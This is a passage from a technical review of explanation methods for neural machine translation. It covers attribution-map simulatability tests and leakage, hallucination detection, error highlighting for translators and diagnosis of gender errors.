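| Layer gradient times activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
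| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |

Saliency, DeepLIFT and gradient times input scored close to integrated gradients. A second measure, which compares characters instead of words, rose and fell with BLEU.

Attention maps from mBART were much less reliable than those from Marian-MT. For German, they lowered the student's score from 26.1 to 25.0 when added, 24.2 when averaged and 24.7 when used as a replacement. Nourbakhsh and colleagues noticed that these maps gave the last source token a high score for every target token. Only multiplication raised the student's score, perhaps because the student could learn large raw scores that magnified the small differences among the other tokens. Value zeroing raised the score under all four operations, which would be expected if the last token had a large weight but little content.

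They also put the maps into the decoder's attention to the source. Most scores fell, even though this seems the natural place for the maps, since both link source tokens to target tokens. Replacing the student's weights with Marian-MT's attention map lowered the score by about 10 points for German and French and 27 for Arabic. The best result was a gain of 4.7 points, from integrated gradients on French.

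The researchers mainly hypothesize that the map's columns follow a fixed translation, so once the student writes a different word, the next column no longer fits what it has written and prevents it from correcting itself. In the encoder, by contrast, they suggest that information about the future becomes available to the whole sequence. This is a plausible account of why the maps help, but it also implies that the student receives information about the answer before writing anything.

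### Predicting the teacher instead of the human translation

In the results so far, the student's score depended on how closely its output matched a human translation. The teacher didn't write that translation, so knowing how the teacher works can't reveal which of several good wordings the translator chose.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore ran a version closer to the original idea of simulatability. Marian-MT translated each source sentence, the explanation methods produced maps for those translations, and the student tried to reproduce the translations. With the best map, the student's score rose from 54.6 to 75.4 for German, from 53.4 to 83.0 for French, and from 59.5 to 82.8 for Arabic, compared with using no maps.

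The order of the methods stayed much the same, with attention and value zeroing at the top and gradient SHAP at the bottom. The result therefore depends less on the human translations, but the student still received a map computed from the text it had to produce. The similar ranking might mean that the same methods are faithful in both settings. It could equally mean that their maps reveal the most about the target text in both settings.

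### What the Attributor adds

To find out why some maps helped more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a small transformer, the *Attributor*, to reproduce the teacher's attribution map from a source sentence and its translation. For each target token, they mainly measured how many of the teacher's three highest-scoring source tokens were also in the Attributor's top three. Two matches out of three gave an overlap of 0.67.

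Methods whose maps the Attributor reproduced well also helped the student most. Across the eight methods, the correlation between overlap and BLEU was between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on the language pair and the way of combining map and attention. The total difference between the reproduced and real maps predicted BLEU poorly. Its correlation with BLEU was even positive, from 0.27 to 0.56, largely because of outliers such as value zeroing, whose maps helped the student a great deal although the Attributor reproduced them badly as a whole. The researchers conclude that the student benefits from what it can imitate, and that the top few tokens matter most.

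Each of these correlations is calculated from only eight methods, so the two strong methods and the weak one, gradient SHAP, influence it heavily. Rank correlations are less sensitive to extreme values, and those between overlap and BLEU were typically between 0.65 and 0.85.

An explanation can also be easy to imitate without being faithful. Suppose a translation model has an odd fault like the one planted in the SOCRAT study, which made "However" trigger informal French. A faithful map would link "However" to "tu", but this link would be hard to predict for a network that had learned ordinary translation patterns. A map that linked "tu" to "you" would be easier to reproduce but less faithful. The correlation therefore suggests that the student test may favour regular maps over accurate ones.

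Leakage could produce the same correlation. The Attributor predicts the map from the source and target, while the student has to recover the target from the source and map. Both tasks become easier when the map follows regularly from the two texts and harder when it's full of noise.

The Attributor reproduced mBART's attention maps more accurately than any others, because the last source token nearly always scored highest. But these maps contained little information about the particular translation, and they lowered the German scores under three of the four operations. A map that is easy to imitate is therefore useful only if it also varies with the target text.

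### How a map can reveal the translation

A map can reveal a lot about the target words even though it contains none of them. For example, the French phrase "la maison blanche" can be translated as "the white house" or "the house that is white". With one token per word, the map for the first translation has three columns and the map for the second has five. A clean map links "blanche" to the second column in the first case and to the fifth in the second. A student that receives the map can tell how long the translation is and where "white" belongs, and therefore which version to write.

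The part-of-speech map also leaks the target words' parts of speech. If a column matches every noun in the source, the target word at that position is a noun. Together, the columns give the student much of the translation's grammatical structure before it has chosen a word.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether any map would help. Random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points, and nearly diagonal maps, which link words in roughly the same order, lowered it by 3 to 4. These results show that the student doesn't benefit from just any extra matrix, but they don't rule out leakage, because a random map contains no information about the target's particular words or order, and a diagonal map contains very little.

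Nourbakhsh and colleagues openly call this design an *oracle* setting, meaning that the explanation may depend on the true answer. They defend it as a controlled way to compare methods, and treat the BLEU scores as relative signs of explanation quality, not as measures of how well the student translates. Every method has the same access to the target text, so on this view the advantage cancels out in the comparison.

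This is a good answer to the complaint that the BLEU scores are too high, but it doesn't settle how the explanation methods rank, because methods with equal access to the target can still reveal different amounts of it. For example, an attention map with one clear peak per column may show the word order precisely, while a saliency map of the same sentence may blur it. The student would then do better with attention even if saliency described the teacher more faithfully.

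Leakage seems to have the strongest evidence. It explains the success of the part-of-speech map and the large gains in matching human translations, and it fits with maps working better in the encoder. Ease of use probably matters too, since scores depended so much on how the map and attention were combined. Faithfulness may contribute, but neither study isolates its effect. The removal test by He and colleagues is another reason for caution, because it ranked integrated gradients above attention.

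The researchers also state several narrower limits. They mostly tested gradient methods because perturbation methods such as LIME and ReAGent would have taken too much computation. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, and tested only translation. They left out attributions to the target tokens the model had already generated. For "L' infirmière est fatiguée", the maps could therefore link "fatiguée" to "tired" but not to "infirmière", the French word that determines its ending.

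### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control for leakage is to withhold the maps at test time, as Pruthi and colleagues did. Attention regularisation would let a translation student learn from the maps during training and then work from the source alone. Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2025) suggested that future models should learn these patterns so that they no longer need the maps at test time. If attention and value zeroing still outperformed the other methods, leakage at test time couldn't be the reason.

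Such a test should use small training sets. When Pruthi and colleagues trained students to answer questions, explanations from the teacher raised the score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 points with 4,000, but made no difference with 16,000. A translation student with 200,000 sentence pairs might learn so much from the translations alone that even excellent explanations would add nothing.

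Researchers could also compare attribution maps with maps made without the teacher that contain a similar amount of information about the target. A word-alignment tool could produce such a map from each sentence pair, with the same number of links as the attribution map. An attribution method's score would count as evidence about the teacher only if it beat the score of the alignment map. The existing random and diagonal maps are much easier to beat.

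Swapping maps between teachers would test whether the maps contain information specific to one model. The student would learn to reproduce Marian-MT's translations, once with Marian-MT's maps and once with maps that mBART produced for the same translations under forced decoding. Marian-MT's maps should help the student more if they are faithful, but both sets would help equally if they contain only general information about the target.

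Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a similar swap for question answering. They asked a language model to predict how another model would answer a new question, with or without the reasoning that model had written for an earlier one. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 percentage points when predicting Llama 3 itself, and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting two other models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task rather than the model, although the reasoning helped more, as expected, in predicting the model that wrote it.

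Hong and Roth also found that the result depends on how the student uses an explanation. For written reasoning, the gains from showing explanations to a language model agreed fairly well with those from training a smaller student on them. For attributions put into words with fixed templates, the agreement was weak or negative. Studies of translation should therefore use several kinds of student, including some that don't build the attribution map into their attention.

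Leakage can also be measured directly. A researcher could hide the source words and test how well a network predicts the translation's length and each target word's part of speech from the map alone. If the methods whose maps allow the most accurate predictions also raise BLEU the most, leakage would be the simplest explanation of the ranking.

These controls don't test whether an explanation conveys the teacher's actual reasons, but planting a fault in the teacher could. Researchers could train a teacher to write informal French after "However", then train students on a small number of its translations, giving each student maps from a different explanation method. They would then test the students on new English sentences without maps. Faithful maps should help a student learn that "However" triggers "tu", while maps that look like ordinary word alignments should not, even if they reveal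 a lot about a translation's wording.

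## Tests in practical use

One practical reason to test explanations on translation, given in the 2021 survey, is that so many people use it. Practical usefulness is also a harder test than faithfulness. An explanation is useful only if it helps someone get a better result, such as catching a bad translation or correcting a wrong word. It should also do this better than a simpler tool that explains nothing. The simplest is often the probability that the translation system assigns to its own output.

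### Translations that ignore their source

Translation systems sometimes produce fluent text that has little to do with the source. Researchers call this a *hallucination*. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) imagine a system that translates a sentence about the view from a window as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". A reader who doesn't know the source language would have no reason to doubt it.

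If a translation ignores its source, a faithful attribution map should give the source little credit. ALTI+ suits this purpose because it divides the credit for each target token between the source and the prefix. Dale and colleagues reduced the map to one number:

source share = (1/n) × Σₜ Σᵢ cₜᵢ

Here cₜᵢ is the contribution of source token i to target token t, and n is the number of target tokens. A low source share suggests a hallucination. If the scores in the invented table for "The nurse is tired" came from ALTI+, the source share would be 0.81.

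They tested this on a German-to-English transformer. Ten earlier methods had picked out 3,415 of its 1.8 million translations as suspicious, and human annotators had labelled 323 of these as hallucinations and 1,044 as milder errors. Dale and colleagues compared the source share with the average log-probability per token and with three tools that use other models:

- *COMET-QE* predicts the quality of a translation.
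- *LaBSE* converts sentences in different languages into vectors, so that the angle between two vectors shows how similar the sentences are in meaning.
- *XNLI* estimates whether the source and the translation each follow from the other.

Each detector was set to catch 90% of the real cases. The table gives the percentage of flagged translations that were real cases. In a "fully detached" translation, the source supports none of the content.

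| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| COMET-QE | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| LaBSE | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 24.1 | 60.4 |

In detecting fully detached translations, the source share was more than twice as precise as log-probability and almost matched LaBSE. In detecting hallucinations of all kinds, it was slightly worse than log-probability. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because the source share is averaged over the whole translation, so a few invented words hardly lower it.

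LaBSE, which is not an explanation method, did best in both columns. But LaBSE must support both languages, while ALTI+ needs only the translation system, so ALTI+ could be more useful for languages that few other tools cover. However, ALTI+ requires access to the system's internals.

Like the removal test by He and colleagues, this test uses only totals, so it doesn't check which words the map connects. The precision figures also apply only to translations that were already suspect, and about one in eleven of these was a hallucination. Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary output, so a larger share of the alarms there would probably be false.

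Dale and colleagues also tried to repair bad translations. For 200 source sentences, they generated alternative translations with random parts of the network switched off, then used each tool to choose one. Three annotators judged the results. Only 20% of the original translations were correct, compared with 49% of those chosen with source share, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. The difference between source share and LaBSE was statistically significant, but the difference between source share and COMET-QE was not. The annotators didn't judge alternatives picked at random, so part of the improvement may have come from generating new translations rather than from how the tools chose among them.

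Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) report better results for attribution in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They altered source sentences to make systems hallucinate and studied how the contributions of individual tokens changed. On English–Chinese and German–English translations, a small detector based on these patterns beat classifiers that used quality estimation or large pretrained models. The pattern of contributions may therefore contain information that a single average discards, though the two studies used different test data and compared attribution with different tools.

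Attention also behaves differently when a model hallucinates. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that attention was more concentrated on a few source tokens in hallucinated translations than in correct ones (0.296 against 0.249) and moved less from one target token to the next (0.082 against 0.124). The decoder seemed to keep attending to the same source positions. These are differences between group averages, which can be highly significant even when many individual translations are hard to classify.

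### Hallucinations in large language models

Most of these results come from dedicated translation systems, and large language models make different kinds of errors. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites earlier research on 100 translation directions in which language models' hallucinations were mostly translations into the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate.

Checking for a low source share is a poor way to detect some of these errors. If a model translates a German sentence into French instead of English, nearly every word may depend on the source, so ALTI+ would probably miss the error.

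Recent work on language models has often used tools that don't explain the translation. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training a model against examples of bad translations. The researchers found these examples with BLASER 2.0-QE, which rates the similarity in meaning between a source and its translation from 1 to 5. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tests whether a language model, given a source and two candidate translations, can identify which one contains a hallucination.

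Some language models also write out their reasoning as they translate, which can look like an explanation of the output. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) describes an automated check for three kinds of error: reasoning that the source doesn't support, reasoning that contradicts itself, and decisions that don't match the final translation. If a model chooses one word in its reasoning but uses another in the translation, that is direct evidence that the reasoning doesn't explain the output. However, a match doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the choice.

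### Marking the wrong words

Developers and translators may want to know which words in a translation are wrong, and researchers have used attribution to find them. They usually apply it to a *quality estimation* model rather than to the translation system. A quality estimation model reads a source text and its finished translation and outputs a single score, so explaining it is similar in form to explaining a sentiment classifier.

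The idea is that if the model gives a translation a low score, the words most responsible for that score are probably the errors. A developer could then mark errors using a model trained only on ratings of whole sentences, which are cheaper to collect than labels for every word.

In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) tested this on translations from Romanian, Estonian and Nepali into English. A word counted as wrong if a professional translator had changed it. They compared attributions with two tools that are not explanation methods, the translation system's log-probability for each word and a tagger trained on word labels. The table gives the probability that a wrong word scores higher than a correct word from the same sentence, so 0.5 is chance.

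| Tool | Romanian | Estonian | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Log-probability in the translation system | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Trained word tagger | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The attributions did about as well as log-probability without needing access to the translation system, but the trained tagger was clearly better on all three languages. The attributions still relied on some word labels. They worked best when calculated at one of the model's later layers, and the researchers chose that layer using a separate set of labelled sentences.

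The choice of layer matters because whether a word is wrong depends on the source and the words around it, and later layers combine this information. LIME, which can't use these layers, barely beat chance when Fomicheva and colleagues ran it on all sentences with at least one error.

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) organised the largest comparison of such methods, a competition between six teams, and described it in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. Annotators rated more than 4,500 translations in four language pairs and highlighted the errors that explained each rating. These highlights were better reference answers than post-edits, because correcting one error can mean changing several words around it. The table uses the same measure as the one above.

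| Entry | Word labels used in training | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT Kyoto | Created automatically | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel, supervised | From human post-edits | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| IST-Unbabel, explanations only | None | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| LIME (baseline) | None | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

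The two IST-Unbabel entries are the most informative, because the same team submitted one that used word labels and one that didn't. Labels improved results on this measure for every language pair, though on German–Chinese the entry without labels did slightly better on the two other measures. The entry without labels used attention weights multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors.

NICT Kyoto's success weakens the main practical argument for using explanations here. The team translated public texts that already had human translations and labelled the words that differed between the two versions. This let it train its model on word labels without annotators, and the model won on three of the four language pairs.

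In *Explaining Errors in Machine Translation with Absolute Gradient Ensembles*, Eksi, Gelbing and colleagues improved gradient explanations by using only the size of each word's score and ignoring whether it was positive or negative. On Romanian–English development data, this raised DeepLIFT from 0.54 to 0.68, above LIME's 0.62, and DeepLIFT took less computation than LIME. Ding and colleagues had preferred signed scores for finding word alignments, so the better choice depends on what the scores are used for.

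As with the classifier that told human translations from machine ones, none of this tells a developer why the translation system made a mistake.

### Diagnosing gender errors

SOCRAT's examples from 2017 suggested that attribution could help diagnose gender errors in translation systems. In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio and colleagues used attributions to reduce such errors. They tested Flan-T5 and mT0, two language models trained to follow instructions, on English sentences such as "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars." The mechanic is a woman, but Flan-T5 translated "The mechanic" into Spanish as the masculine "El mecánico."

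In one study of translation models, the English pronoun's integrated-gradients score for the translated profession was about 14% lower when the models got a woman's gender wrong than when they got it right, although the table's caption implies the opposite. The overall pattern is less clear. The pronoun scored higher for women than for men in six of eight comparisons, yet the models were less accurate for women in all eight. The pronoun's influence was apparently often too weak to overcome the models' preference for masculine forms.

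To fix the problem, the researchers took four sentences in which the pronoun had scored especially low, translated them by hand, and put them at the start of the prompt as examples. They compared this with using four randomly chosen examples. The table shows the percentage of professions that Flan-T5 translated with the correct gender.

| Examples in the prompt | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 67.5 |
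| Four chosen at random | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Four chosen by attribution | 72.2 | 69.8 |

This is one of the few experiments in which explaining a translation model led to a measured improvement and was compared with a simple alternative. For Spanish, the random examples accounted for more than half of the improvement. Choosing examples by attribution added another 3.3 percentage points for Spanish and 2.4 for German.

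However, the comparison gives attribution an advantage. Each sentence mentions a second person whose gender is unknown, so the researchers had to choose a gender for that person in the example translations. They tried three ways of choosing it and reported the best result for the examples selected by attribution, but for the random examples they reported only the result with randomly assigned genders.

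The four examples also came from the same collection as the test sentences. One of them contained the word "clerk", and Attanasio and colleagues think this helped the model translate "clerk" correctly elsewhere. The gap between men and women narrowed for some professions, such as appraisers and therapists, but widened for others, such as farmers and veterinarians.

A more demanding alternative would be to choose examples that the model had translated with the wrong gender, which requires only the model's output and the correct answer. If these worked just as well, developers wouldn't need attributions for the repair, even if attributions had given them the idea.

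### Finding out when earlier sentences matter

Some translation systems read earlier sentences as well as the current one, for instance to decide whether English "they" should be "ils" or "elles" in French. PECoRe, which Sarti and colleagues introduced in their work on plausibility, looks for places where this context changed the output:

1. The system translates a sentence with its context.
2. Forced decoding gives the probabilities for the same translation without the context.
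3. PECoRe selects the target tokens whose probabilities changed most.
4. For each of these, contrastive attribution scores the words in the earlier sentences.

The best overall measure for selecting tokens was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary:

D = Σᵥ p(v with context) × log [p(v with context) / p(v without context)]

Suppose the model gives "elles" a probability of 0.8 and "ils" 0.2 with the context, but 0.3 and 0.7 without it. Then D is 0.53. If the context doesn't change the probabilities, D is 0.

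PECoRe found errors that a standard test would probably have missed. In a rugby match report, a system translated the score "26-00" as "26:00", as if it were a time. PECoRe linked this to "10:00", the kick-off time in the previous sentence. In another text, the translation used the wrong pronoun, "elles", for a king and a woman. PECoRe linked this to a "mob of market women" mentioned earlier.

Much of the benefit, however, comes from simply comparing the translations with and without context. Without the context, the system translated the score as "26", so a developer who compared the two would already have noticed that the earlier sentence caused a change. The attribution adds the likely source of the problem, "10:00". This might save time in a long document, but Sarti and colleagues didn't measure how much time it saved or whether developers fixed more errors. They tested PECoRe mainly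 by its agreement with human annotations, which measures plausibility.

Comparing outputs with and without context can also show when there is no use of context to explain. On 250 sentences with ambiguous pronouns, one system chose the right pronoun in 83%, but it did so because of the context in only 58%. In the other 25%, it was right without the context, for example because its default masculine form happened to be correct. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate how well the system used context.

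### What translators found useful

In *Exploring NMT Explainability for Translators Using NMT Visualising Tools*, Gonzalez-Saez, Nakhlé and colleagues (2024) reviewed eight tools and found only one made for translators. They then built demonstrations of several displays and discussed them with six translators, using the same ten English sentences each time. The displays included attention weights, attribution heatmaps, lists of the most probable next words, and the tree of translations that beam search had considered.

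The translators preferred the word lists and the tree because these offered alternatives. For "requested", the French list included "demander", "exiger", "prier" and "solliciter", which a translator could use straight away. They found attention the most complicated display and attribution only mildly meaningful. When the system translated "calls" into Chinese as a word for "appeal", the heatmap showed sensible grammatical links, which left them unsure whether to trust it.

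This result may reflect the particular attribution method as much as attribution in general. The heatmaps used gradient times input, which had done very badly on transformers in earlier tests with word alignments and substitute models. Participants might have found better heatmaps more useful. The study also recorded opinions and didn't measure whether any display made translations faster or better.

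Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, did measure results. Their study involved 42 professional translators, of whom 24 corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch in the main task. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Each translator worked under one of four conditions:

- *No highlights*
- *Highlights from earlier editors*, which marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed
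- *Highlights from XCOMET*, a quality estimation model trained on errors marked by people
- *Highlights from uncertainty*, which marked words whose log-probability varied most when the researchers ran the translation system ten times with random parts switched off

The study tests how much it can help to mark errors, and the highlights from earlier editors show what an unusually good marking tool might offer. It doesn't test explanations directly, because none of these highlights came from attributions.

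Even those highlights didn't consistently make translators faster. Two-thirds of the translators who used highlights were slower on biomedical texts than they were on similar texts without highlights, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights. Sarti and colleagues think that checking terminology in the biomedical texts took time, while style problems in the social media posts were quick to fix.

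Italian translators edited more of the text with highlights (12% to 16%) than without them (5%), while Dutch translators edited less (9% to 11%, compared with 14%). Each group had only three translators, but the researchers found that the difference between the languages was consistent across individuals.

Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors. The uncertainty highlights performed strongly for a signal that comes directly from the translation system and offers no explanation. They marked every planted error in both languages and overall predicted edits about as well as XCOMET did.

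Most translators nevertheless said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors, and some called them a distraction. An attribution tool that marked errors perfectly might therefore still disappoint its users. Attribution could also give a reason for each mark, but *QE4PE* didn't test that. Sarti and colleagues suggest adding proposed corrections to justify the highlights, which is close to what the translators in the 2024 focus group liked.

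Translators sometimes depart from other kinds of automatic advice too. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) examines data from post-editors who chose among several machine translations, including some by large language models, with a predicted quality score shown beside each. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first in the final assessment, although the predicted scores had ranked it fifth on average. NLLB, a dedicated translation model, ranked second by predicted score but did much worse in the final assessment.

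*TranslationCorrect* (2025) describes another tool that predicts errors for translators, and a user study that compares it with Microsoft Excel. The study can show whether people work better with the whole tool, but not how much the error predictions contribute, because the two programs differ in many other ways.

### Readers

Most people who use machine translation are neither developers nor professional translators, and they often don't know the source language. None of these studies tested an explanation on them. An attribution map would help such readers little. In the Dutch translation that turned "her" into "his", a reader would have to know both languages to see why it matters that "zijn" depended on "leraar", and someone who knew both could read the original instead.

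Readers can benefit when developers use attributions to detect or repair bad translations. In the experiment by Dale and colleagues, choosing alternative translations by source share would have given readers far fewer hallucinations without showing them an attribution map. Choosing by LaBSE score would have reduced hallucinations further. The wide use of translation is therefore a good reason to test whether explanations help developers improve a system, but it isn't evidence that readers need the explanations.
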